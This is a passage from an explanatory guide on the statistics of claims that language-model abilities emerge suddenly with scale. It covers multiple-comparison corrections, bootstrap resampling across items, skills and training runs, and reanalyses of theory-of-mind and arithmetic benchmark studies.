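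Confirming a curve's label on new items cannot remove the effect of luck in training, because both halves of the items test the same models. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to count, using 250 random seeds at each size. The seed with the highest breakthroughness produced a sudden jump, while the seed with the highest linearity produced a steady climb, even though the task and training data were the same.

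Evaluators should also correct for the number of tasks they searched. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of any false jump by the number of comparisons. For a 5% risk across 200 tasks, each task can have a risk of only 0.025%. On 50 four-choice items, a model must then gain at least 32 points over a guessing model. If the search covers seven steps per task, the requirement rises to 36 points. With 1,000 items per task and one step, a gain of about 7 points is enough. Evaluators who want a list of candidates may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false labels on the list, because this detects more real jumps.

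Finally, a report should give the number of flat and smooth tasks alongside the emergent ones. Wei describes emergent abilities as widely prevalent, and readers can judge that claim only if they know how many tasks were examined. Wei and colleagues published this information for BIG-bench, but a list of 137 emergent abilities does not include it. The flat tasks also help readers estimate how many emergent labels are false.

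### Jumps too large to be noise

Some jumps are far too large to be due to chance. GPT-3's rise from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition would be more than ten standard errors even on a test of 50 items. On MMLU's 14,042 questions, the difference between two models has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so the gains that Wei and colleagues report there would remain significant after any correction for multiple comparisons.

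A jump that recurs in other models is also strong evidence against noise. The probability of a chance gain of 15 points on 50 items is about 4% in one model family, but only about 0.2% in both of two given families. The arithmetic jump appears in both GPT-3 and LaMDA, though at different sizes. Du and colleagues tested their own models on the three BIG-bench tasks they had kept, and performance again stayed flat and then rose. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that the jumps cannot all be a mirage, and this is clearly correct as far as noise is concerned.

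The flat tasks suggest that noise does not explain most of the list either. Suppose every task had 50 four-choice items and was labeled emergent if any of three families showed a jump at the last step. About 12% of the tasks on which all models guess would then be mislabeled as emergent. If the 45 flat tasks are the other 88%, about six of the 67 emergent labels are false. If a jump at any of seven steps had been enough, about 17 would be false. These estimates are rough because some tasks have fewer items or options, and the estimates exclude gradual improvements that noise made look sudden.

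The eight curves that Wei and colleagues chose to illustrate emergence are among the clearest they had. Those curves don't establish that the other tasks on the list are emergent, and a task with 32 items needs its own evidence.

A gain can also be real without being sudden. On MMLU, the Gopher and Chinchilla models with 7 billion parameters scored near chance, and the next sizes tested were 280 billion for Gopher and 70 billion for Chinchilla. Performance could have climbed steadily between those sizes, and more test items would not show whether it did. Only models of intermediate size, or checkpoints from the larger ones, could show how abrupt the improvement was.

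## Resample items, skills, models and training runs

After labelling a curve, evaluators can check how easily the label could have been different. They usually do this with the bootstrap, which resamples the data at random, with replacement, many times and repeats the whole analysis on each sample. The bootstrap needs only a record of which items each model got right, so evaluators don't have to collect new answers.

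### The bootstrap for a scaling curve

For a test of 100 items, one round goes like this:

1. Draw 100 items at random from the 100, putting each one back after drawing it. Some items will appear more than once, and about 37 will not appear at all.
2. Recompute every model's score on this same draw.
3. Refit the curve, or reapply the labelling rule, exactly as in the original analysis.
4. Record whether a jump appears and, if so, at which model.

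Suppose four models score 25%, 28%, 38% and 60%, and a skill counts as emerging at the first model above 40%. Over 1,000 resamples, the skill will emerge at the fourth model about 70% of the time and at the third about 30%. The original curve places emergence at the fourth model and doesn't show this uncertainty.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) considers the bootstrap unnecessary for an average score because a formula gives the standard error directly. Miller makes an exception for complicated estimates. The location of a jump is one such estimate.

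Every model has to be scored on the same draw of items because the same items tend to be hard for different models. If two models each have a standard error of 3 points and their item results have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 3.0 points. Drawing items separately for each model would ignore the correlation and give 4.2 points. This reduction in standard error disappears near the floor, because models that guess independently have uncorrelated results.

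The bootstrap does not correct for the luck that made a curve stand out, so it cannot replace split-half confirmation. If four models that are only guessing happen to score 24%, 26%, 24% and 38%, the bootstrap resamples will centre on those scores, and about half of them will show a gain of at least 14 points from the third model to the fourth.

Evaluators can redraw other things besides items, and each choice answers a different question.

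| Unit redrawn | Question it answers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Items within each skill | Would other items for these skills give the same curve? | Results for each item |
| Whole skills | Would other skills of this kind give the same curve? | Many skills |
| Model families | Would other developers' models show the jump? | Several unrelated families |
| Training runs | Would the same models, trained again, show it? | Several runs at each size |

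### Why more items do not settle a claim about skills

Most evaluators resample only items, which treats the skills as fixed, as if the claim covered only those skills. A claim about language skills in general also has to account for the skills that someone else might have listed.

Let S be the number of skills and n the number of items for each. Let σ_skill be the standard deviation of the true scores across skills, and σ_item the standard deviation of results on individual items within a skill. If the skills are a random sample from a much larger set, the variance of the average score is

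Var = σ²_skill / S + σ²_item / (S × n).

Suppose σ_skill is 0.15 and σ_item is 0.45. The table gives the standard errors for three designs.

| Design | Total items | Skills held fixed | Skills allowed to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 skills, 50 items each | 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.036 |
| 20 skills, 500 items each | 10,000 | 0.0045 | 0.034 |
| 40 skills, 25 items each | 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.028 |

With 20 skills of 50 items each, resampling only the items understates the standard error by a factor of about 2.6. Writing ten times as many items barely reduces the standard error, because the first term of the formula does not contain n. Spreading the same 1,000 items over twice as many skills reduces it more. This requires no extra answers from the models, but someone has to define 20 more skills.

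The difference can change whether an ability counts as emergent. Suppose a model scores 45% in the first design, and the threshold for emergence is 40%. The score will fall below the threshold in about one round in 5,000 if evaluators redraw only the items, but in about one round in 12 if they redraw the skills.

To resample skills, evaluators should draw 20 skills with replacement and keep all the items of each skill drawn. Also resampling the items within those skills would count the random variation from item sampling twice, because the observed skill scores already include it. In this example, that would raise the standard error from 0.036 to 0.039. The bootstrap understates the standard error when there are very few skills, by about 11% for five.

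The more the gain between two models varies across skills, the more a jump in the average score depends on which skills were chosen. If all 20 skills gain 20 points, the choice of skills makes little difference, even if some are much harder than others. If half of them gain 40 points and the rest gain nothing, the average gain is still 20 points, but the choice of skills alone gives it a standard error of 4.5 points. Evaluators should therefore check the gain on each skill before trusting a jump in the average.

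### Clark's argument about language materials

The psychologist Herbert Clark made the same argument about experiments in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). Psychologists treated their participants as a sample of all people, but analysed the words and sentences in an experiment as if no others existed. As Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) explain in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, Clark argued that words and sentences have quirks just as people do, so several responses to the same word are not independent evidence.

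Barr and colleagues illustrate the problem with a pet-food company that compares two recipes over 56 meals. Only seven cats ate those meals, so the evidence for one recipe is weaker than it first looks. For a claim about cats in general, the sample size is closer to seven than to 56. Similarly, for a claim about skills in general, 1,000 items that test 20 skills are closer to 20 observations than to 1,000.

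In simulations of such experiments, Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* found that tests allowing for variation in only people or only materials could produce false positives at ten times the intended rate or more, such as 50% instead of 5%.

Many psychologists tested each result twice, once across people and once across materials, and accepted it if it passed both tests. Barr and colleagues show that this still produces too many false positives when effects vary across both people and materials. Evaluators would repeat the mistake if they resampled skills in one analysis and training runs in another, then accepted any jump that passed both. It is safer to resample skills and training runs together in every round. Barr and colleagues also warn against statistical models in which materials differ in difficulty but all respond equally to the treatment. For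 scaling curves, the equivalent mistake is to assume that skills differ in difficulty but all improve equally with scale.

*New Report* (2026), guidance on AI evaluations from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", the score on the questions in a benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", the score on the wider set of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error, so two models may differ significantly on benchmark accuracy but not on generalized accuracy. A developer who wants to know whether a model passes a particular test needs only benchmark accuracy, but a claim that an ability has emerged nearly always concerns generalized accuracy.

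Miller measured how much the grouping of questions affects standard errors in real benchmarks. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error for one Anthropic model was 0.44 if the calculation treated the questions as independent and 1.34 if it allowed for shared passages, so the questions provided about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only a tenth, so evaluators have to measure the effect of grouping for each test. The same calculation can be used with questions grouped by skill instead of by passage.

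### How small a set of items can be

Large models are expensive to test, so some evaluators use micro-benchmarks, small sets of items meant to give the same result as a full benchmark. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested four methods of choosing them, using published results from hundreds of models. For each method and set size, they found the smallest gap in full-benchmark scores at which the small set would rank two models correctly at least 80% of the time.

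With ten items, no selection method could reliably rank models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro or 4 points apart on BIG-Bench Hard. With 25 items from MMLU-Pro, just over half of the comparisons between models with 8 billion parameters were unreliable. Separating models with similar scores often took about 250 items, and with that many, random selection did about as well as the specialised methods.

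A random draw also has the advantage that its expected scaling curve is the same as the full benchmark's. Anchor Points, one of the four methods, picks items that put models in the same order as the full benchmark does. A set can preserve that order and still change the distances between scores, which determine whether a curve looks sudden. However, Yauney and colleagues mainly compare small sets with the full benchmark, so a reliable small set can still have the full benchmark's flaws.

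Scores on small test sets also vary because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on several mathematics tests, changing only the random seed used to sample answers. It reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on tests of 30 and 40 questions. The upper figures are probably ranges rather than standard deviations, since the standard deviation for 30 independent answers cannot exceed about 9 points. Even so, one or two lucky answers can change how models rank on tests this small.

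Averaging several answers to each question reduces this variation. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Compared with one answer per question, two cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half. More answers can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

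The best use of extra computation depends on the task. NIST compared two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On the first, which tests reading simple tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than others, so adding questions would help most. On the second, which tests judging whether arguments are valid, performance varied less between questions and the models answered each one less consistently, so repeated answers are more useful there.

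### Redrawing models

A scaling curve has few models, and developers choose their sizes deliberately, so it makes little sense to redraw the sizes at random. About a third of redraws from GPT-3's eight sizes would leave out the largest model, and with it any jump at the last step. This would only confirm that the jump depends on the largest model, which is clear from the curve.

Resampling whole model families, with each family's sizes kept together, is better. But with three families, one resample in nine will on average contain the same family three times, and the resulting interval is hardly more informative than the three curves side by side.

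Public leaderboards list thousands of models, but far fewer are independent. In *AI Cartography*, a study of more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out that many entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Resampling entries individually would treat these related models as separate evidence and make the interval too narrow.

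Hardy and colleagues also estimated how much raw scores rise with model size, and how much this slope varies between benchmarks, architectures, contributors and types of training. They estimated the slope's reliability at 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means it varied across these settings by almost as much as its average value. A slope based on an estimate of general ability was far more stable, with a reliability of 0.97. A curve of raw scores from one model family on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence about other families and benchmarks.

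### Redrawing training runs

Developers start training from random parameter values and usually shuffle the training text, so the same recipe can produce different models. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in their starting values. They report that the standard deviation between runs is generally well below the 95% margin of error from the items. But a 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, so the table shows the margin divided by 1.96, which can be compared directly with the standard deviation. All figures are in percentage points.

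| Benchmark | Items | Standard deviation between runs | Standard error from items |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 100 | 2.15 | 4.2 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.11 | 2.0 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 |

On small tests, the items cause more error than the training run, but on some large tests the training run causes more. The ten runs also saw their training text in the same order, so the figures leave out variation from text order. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) varied both the starting values and the order during fine-tuning, and found that variation between runs was about twice the error bar that evaluators usually quote.

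These differences are too small to create a 30-point jump. The differences near a jump matter more, but the ten runs don't show them for MMLU, because they averaged 25.9% at the end of training, barely above guessing. Madaan and colleagues also trained one model with 13 billion parameters for longer, and its MMLU score jumped after about 800 billion tokens. They trained it only once, so we can't tell whether another run would have jumped at the same point.

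van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, provide evidence that training is often stable. They compared ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy began to improve around step 1,000 whatever the size or seed, and only two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, had clearly unusual scores. This does not rule out large differences near a jump, since on harder tests such as WinoGrande every model stayed at the guessing rate. Runs with similar scores also gave different answers. At the end of training, their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A filter built on one run's answers would therefore keep somewhat different items from a filter built on another's.

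Zhao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that training runs at the same model size can either succeed or fail. They trained 200 small models on addition at each size, and the results split into a successful and an unsuccessful group. The most common score jumped abruptly at one size, but the average score and the share of runs scoring above 20% mostly rose gradually. Some runs succeeded at sizes below the jump, where most still failed.

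Part of the change was abrupt even across all the runs. No model with two layers could add the longer numbers, but some with three layers could. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a minimum capacity for the task, which a curve with one run per size can easily fail to show.

They found a similar split in 80 runs that learned to turn statements into questions. Most of the six-layer models followed the correct grammatical rule every time, but some never did, despite training on the same data. But averaging over runs does not always smooth a curve. When Zhao and colleagues varied the training data instead of model size, the average jumped from near zero to 80% once a tenth of the sentences favoured the correct rule.

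Suppose that a training run either succeeds and scores 90% or fails and scores zero, and that the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score over many runs rises from 9% to 81% in steps of 18 points. But a developer who trains one model at each size can't see that rise, because every point on the curve is either zero or 90%.

| Curve from one run per size | Probability |
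|---|---|
| One clean jump, at the second size | 9% |
| One clean jump, at the third size | 20% |
| One clean jump, at the fourth size | 20% |
| One clean jump, at the fifth size | 9% |
| Rises and falls | 41% |
| No change | 2% |

More than half of these curves would look like textbook cases of emergence, but the jump would occur at different model sizes in different curves. Redrawing items would not reveal this. On 1,000 items, a successful run's score of 90% has a standard error of about 1 point, so the jump stays in the same place in every redraw. Using the same seed number at every size does not help either, because it produces unrelated starting values in models of different sizes, as Zhao and colleagues note.

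Developers with several runs at each size can resample the runs within each size. Zhao and colleagues did this 1,000 times to put intervals around their averages. Developers with only one run per size can't do this, and should report that their intervals leave out variation in training. Those who can add a few runs should add them at the sizes around the jump and plot every run separately. Three runs are a weak check. At a size where a fifth of runs succeed, all three will fail about half the time, while ten will all fail about 11% of the time.

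It is uncertain how far this applies to the largest models, because Zhao and colleagues used small models or larger ones that they had partly reset. In their MMLU experiment, the runs with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups by score, while the runs with 1.5 billion parameters all scored around the guessing rate or above after training on the same data. Variation between runs may therefore matter mainly near the size where an ability first becomes learnable, which is also where researchers claim emergence.

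### Narrow intervals around the wrong answer

Resampling cannot recover items or skills that were left out. In the plural test from the first section, scores on the 200 irregular nouns that the builder kept rose 34 points between the two largest models. Resampling those nouns gives a 95% interval of roughly 25 to 43 points. The gain across all 400 nouns was 21 points, which is outside the interval because the resamples include only irregular nouns like "mouse" and "crisis", not regular ones like "table".

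Adding more items of the same kind would make this worse. With 2,000 items about irregular nouns and the same scores, the interval would narrow to about 31 to 37 points, which would look more precise but lie further from the true gain.

Resampling skills has the same limit, because it can only draw from skills already on the list. Skill-Mix left out situational irony, so that skill can't appear in any resample of its 101 skills. The variance formula treats the listed skills as a random sample. If someone picked them by hand, the interval describes only skills that the same person would have picked.

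## Repeat the test on alternative items

To learn how models would do on questions outside the original test, evaluators need an alternative set of items meant to test the same skill. This differs from holding out skills, as in the Skill-Mix training experiment, because only the items change.

| Alternative set | What it checks | What else could change the scores |
|---|---|---|
| New items written by the original procedure | Whether models had learned the published items | The new items may be harder |
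| The same items with new names or numbers | Whether success depends on surface details | Larger numbers make arithmetic harder |
| Items with a changed premise, so that the right answer changes | Whether the model uses the premise | The new premise may need extra knowledge |
| The same content in another format | How much of the score comes from the format | Some models have practised the format |
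| Items balanced between model families | Whether the result depends on items that suit one family | The removed items may have measured a real difference |

The first result can be right even if models score lower on an alternative set. Suppose every new item is one unit harder on the scale of a simple item response model (a = 1, no guessing). Four models would then score as follows.

| Model | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
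|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original items | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Harder items | 8% | 27% | 60% | 87% |
| Drop, in points | 12 | 23 | 20 | 8 |

The models keep their order, but the middle two lose far more than the largest. Unequal drops alone therefore do not show that some models had memorised the original items. The steepest rise in scores also moves from the first two steps to the second alone, although the models are the same. If the models' ranking changes by more than sampling error can explain, a uniform rise in difficulty cannot be the whole explanation.

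### Did theory of mind emerge?

Psychologists often test children's theory of mind with false-belief tasks, in which a character believes something that the child knows is untrue. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave nine models 40 such tasks. Research assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote new stories for the tasks, in case the models had seen the classic ones.

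Half of the tasks involved unexpected contents. For example, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the model completes a sentence about what Sam believes is inside. The other half involved an unexpected transfer. For example, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves it to a box, and the model completes a sentence about where John will look. Each task had one question about the facts and two about the belief, and a reversed version had the same three questions with the two answers swapped. A model solved a task only if it got all six questions right.

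Models with up to 6.7 billion parameters solved almost none of the tasks. The first version of GPT-3's largest model, davinci-001, solved about 30%. Its successor davinci-002, from January 2022, solved 70%, and davinci-003, from November 2022, solved 93%, about the level of nine-year-old children. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of better language skills.

*Making sense of transformer success* presents Kosinski's findings as a size threshold, with no theory of mind below 100 billion parameters. The original scores do not support this reading well, because all three davinci models have an estimated 175 billion parameters. The rise from 30% to 93% across them must come from something other than size, such as changes in training.

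### Ullman's altered stories

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) took one story of each kind and either changed a premise so that the character should no longer hold the false belief or asked about a different character. The table gives the probability that GPT-3.5, Kosinski's best model, assigned to the wrong answer.

| Change | Wrong answer | Probability |
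|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | The same | 98% |
| A trusted friend has told Sam to ignore the label | The same | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | The same | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers instead of in them | The same | 97% |
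| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | The same | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks it is where John left it | 99% |

The story in which Sam fills the bag herself clearly tests the same skill as the originals, because the model only has to work out what she knows from having filled it. The story with the transparent bag also requires the model to know that Sam can see through it. Ullman acknowledges that failure on the story with the cat on the containers may reflect poor understanding of the scene or of spatial relations.

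Two of the cat stories are also somewhat unclear. The story with the phone call still says that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which seems inconsistent with the call. The last story says the same of Mark, although he moved the cat himself. Most people would probably still give the intended answers, but an evaluator should test the stories on some people before counting the model's answers as errors.

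Surface details of the prompt also affect the results. When a second question asked which snack Sam loves eating, GPT-3.5 answered correctly for the transparent bag, assigning 58% probability to popcorn and 36% to chocolate. An earlier version of Ullman's paper reported a failure on this question as well, which Ullman traced to an extra space in the prompt.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) replied that a few failures on two of the 40 tasks are weak evidence of how often a model fails. Failures can also have causes unrelated to the ability being tested. A child may miss a question on an intelligence test because it mentions a regatta, and a model may fail a theory-of-mind task because it doesn't understand transparency.

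Ullman had anticipated the first objection with an analogy. If a machine answers 100 small multiplications correctly but cannot do 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers, and an average score above 99% would hide this. One kind of failure can therefore be enough to refute a claim about a general method. The argument works against the claim that GPT-3.5 had a robust theory of mind, but it does not give a failure rate, especially since Ullman described only some of the variations tried.

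### What the revised test changed

Kosinski also rewrote the tasks after comments from reviewers and added three true-belief controls to each. In the controls for the popcorn story, Sam looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains. Each task now had eight stories, including the reversed versions, and a model had to answer both questions about every story correctly to pass, 16 in all.

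| Model | Tasks solved, first version | Tasks solved, revised version | Implied accuracy per question, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | 70% | 5% | 83% |
| davinci-003 | 93% | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | – | 75% | 98% |

On the first set of items, the largest rise came with davinci-002 in January 2022, but on the revised set it came with GPT-4 in June 2023. Revising the items therefore delayed the apparent emergence of theory of mind by almost a year and a half.

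The last column assumes that a model has the same chance of answering each question correctly and that its answers are independent. Under those assumptions, accuracy per question rises by about 8 points at each step, while the share of tasks solved rises by 15 points and then 55. Real answers within a task are probably related, so these figures are rough, but all-or-nothing scoring must account for some of the late jump.

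Counting a task as solved only when every answer is right also affects how we should read the controls. According to Kosinski, davinci-003's score fell from 90% to 60% when the stories were rewritten, and to 20% when the controls were added. The second drop may not mean that the model often relied on a simple rule, such as assuming that the character is always wrong, because adding the controls also raised the number of questions per task from four to 16. A model that solves 60% of four-question tasks gets about 88% of questions right, if its answers are independent, and at that accuracy it would solve only 13% of 16-question tasks. So davinci-003 could have fallen to 20% without being any worse on the controls than on the false-belief stories. Separate scores for each type of story would be a better test of whether it used the simple rule.

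The first drop, from 90% to 60%, came from the rewritten stories. Rewriting may have removed clues that gave the answer away, made the stories harder, or both. GPT-4's score fell less, from 95% on the original items to 75% on the full revised test. It solved stories much like Ullman's trusted-friend story, so at least some of the alterations that made GPT-3.5 fail did not reliably make GPT-4 fail.

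### Later evidence on theory of mind

Later models and tests have added to the successes. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) lists several studies in which models did well on tests designed for people, such as tests of indirect requests and misdirection. For *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2026), Street, Siy and colleagues wrote new questions about nested beliefs, such as what one person thinks another believes a third person knows. GPT-4 beat adults at the sixth level of nesting.

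Street and colleagues' items are harder than a popcorn story, but they do not replace Ullman's test, because a model might follow a long chain of stated beliefs and still be misled by a label the character cannot read. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) likewise welcome Kosinski's controls but ask for more to rule out learned associations.

Another approach is to look at how a model solves the items. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) compared false-belief stories with stories about photographs that no longer match the scene. Although a photograph has no mind, Qwen2.5-14B used a similar internal signal for a mismatch between a representation and the world in both kinds of story. This suggests that false-belief items partly test a more general skill. Sahin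 and colleagues leave open whether the model also has processes specific to beliefs.

The models named in these two 2026 studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how the newest models handle altered stories. Ullman's eight stories have been public since 2023 and may be in the newest models' training data, so testing them well requires newly written alterations.

### Rebuilt arithmetic tests

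*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) also tested models on alternatives to GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. People wrote about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K on the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solved them. The first version of the paper reported that scores dropped by up to 13 points on the new problems, and a later version reported drops of up to 8. Some model families did worse on the new problems at nearly every size, while the leading models' scores changed little.

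When a model scores near 80%, the difference between its scores on the two tests has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Chance could therefore explain a drop of 2 points but is unlikely to explain a drop of 8. Matching the two tests on human solve rates makes it less likely that a drop occurs because the alternative items are harder.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. GPT-4o's score hardly changed. In a further test, they added an irrelevant detail to each problem, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average, and scores fell by up to 65%.

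New names leave a problem's difficulty almost the same, but larger numbers can make the arithmetic harder. Adding an irrelevant detail also tests whether a model can decide what to ignore, so a large drop there does not show that the model cannot do the original arithmetic. A small drop on the templates may be due to chance. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each problem in every version, its score on the 100 originals would have a standard error of 4 points, so that score could easily have been a few points too high by chance.

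These results are for models from 2023 and 2024. More recent evidence comes from translating problems, which also keeps the mathematics fixed. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that 48.3% of the items in MGSM, a multilingual arithmetic test, were unexpectedly easy or hard compared with their English versions. This share reached 63% in Swahili and Telugu, so a curve built from English problems may have a different shape in those languages.

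### The same content in another format

A developer can prepare a model for a type of test without showing it any of the test's questions, for example by adding question-and-answer data to its training text or by choosing training data that raises benchmark scores. Testing the model on new questions alone cannot reveal this. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call the practice *training on the test task* and consider it legitimate or at least unavoidable.

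They tested 56 base models, meaning models that had not been turned into chat assistants, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They described a model's score A by

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here C is the computation used in training, c is the point of emergence and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. The advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

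Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests. For GSM8K, it was about 600,000 mathematics problems. This reduced the newer models' advantage to about half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant. In a further check, they fine-tuned only older models, which then scored 9 and 22 points higher than untuned copies. Giving both groups more practice removed these gaps as well.

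Equal practice also changed the models' rankings, by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K. Before it, the Pythia models scored no better than guessing on either test, and Qwen 1.5 was ahead of Llama 2. Afterward, all three families followed similar curves.

To study emergence, they fine-tuned the older models in stages and located the point of emergence on MMLU at each stage.

| Practice examples | 0 | 6,400 | 16,000 | 64,000 |
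|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point of emergence, in training operations | 1.3 × 10²² | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Fit of a straight line (R²) | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

With practice, emergence occurred at about one twenty-third of the original computation, roughly a drop from a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters to one with 410 million. A linear fit to the logarithm of computation explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63% without practice. A forecaster using the practised models would have predicted the improvement much earlier.

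Part of this change comes from the format. In the usual version of MMLU, the prompt lists four lettered options and the model answers with a letter. In a *cloze* version, the evaluator checks which option's text the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. With this scoring, the newer models' advantage on MMLU almost disappeared and scores rose more smoothly, without any fine-tuning. ARC and HellaSwag normally use the cloze format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote them as multiple choice, gaps of 12 and 11 points opened between newer and older models, and the scores showed emergence.

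These results suggest that MMLU's sudden rise partly reflects when models learn to answer with letters. The rise on multiple-choice MMLU also remained under the Brier score, so changing the metric, as Schaeffer and colleagues had recommended, does not always remove a sudden rise.

The fine-tuning results for GSM8K are harder to interpret. Fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems probably teaches models some mathematics as well as the form of the test. If so, the adjusted curve shows how well models of each size can learn such problems from the same training, rather than what they could do before it. This matters for a claim about emergence because a small model may be able to learn an ability it doesn't yet have.

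### The position of the right answer

Even with the same questions and format, scores can depend on how often each answer option is correct. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,348 models on BIG-Bench Hard. Two Mistral models got nearly the same total on questions about humorous names, but one did about 30 points better when the right answer was A, and the other did about 35 points better when it was C.

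In a navigation task from the same benchmark, the right answer is "No" for 145 items and "Yes" for 105. Suppose a model gets 90% of the "No" items and 40% of the "Yes" items right. It would score 69% on this set and 61% on an alternative set with the proportions reversed, even though its navigation ability is the same.

Luo and colleagues estimated how much each model's score depended on which answers were correct. When they removed this effect from the scores, two models whose totals differed by only 14 items out of 5,761 moved hundreds of places in the ranking, in opposite directions. They also found that the effect was stronger when answers were scored by letter than by the text of the options. Items with different correct answers may also differ in content, so some of what they removed may not be bias.

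### Items that favour one model family

In psychology, a test item shows *differential item functioning* if people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of getting it right. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to descendants of Llama and Qwen in *Differential item functioning as an item-level diagnostic for LLM benchmarks*. Li reports that in five of six benchmarks, more than a third of the items strongly favoured one family among models with the same total score.

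Lee and colleagues found two features of questions that predicted which family would do better on them, and used these features to sort held-out questions. The two families had nearly tied on BIG-Bench Hard and on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, but either could lead by 6 to 11 points depending on which questions the researchers chose.

Suppose Llama models lead by 8 points on half of a test's items and Qwen models lead by 8 points on the other half. The families tie on the whole test, but a test builder who keeps only one half reports an 8-point lead. If a threshold for emergence lies between the two families' scores on that half, the ability seems to have emerged in only one family.

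Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested the opposite choice, keeping the items that least favour particular model families. They split the organisations and people who had uploaded the models into two halves. They chose items using the models from one half and ranked the models from the other, then swapped the halves. The new sets kept half of the items, with the same balance of topics and difficulty as the full test. The table shows how often two models from different families swapped order when their scores on the full test were within 1 point of each other.

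| Benchmark | Items that favour families least | Random items, matched on topic and difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

As with BigCodeBench-Hard, the smaller number of items alone could explain the changes on WinoGrande. On the other four benchmarks, the chosen items caused many more reversals than random sets did. Near-tied models from the same family also changed places about 10 points more often than they did on random sets, so differences between families are only part of the cause.

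No family gained on every benchmark. Two language models compared the contents of favoured and neutral items and found no clear difference in subject matter. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of model pairs from different families changed order. A jump of 30 points is therefore unlikely to come from family-specific items alone. But this check is needed for a claim that one developer's model has an ability and another's narrowly lacks it.

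If one model family is better at long stories, balancing the test by removing the items that show this would hide a true difference. Zheng and Yang warn that their sets are meant for testing whether a ranking is stable, and that the sets do not justify deleting the other items.

### Building a fair alternative set

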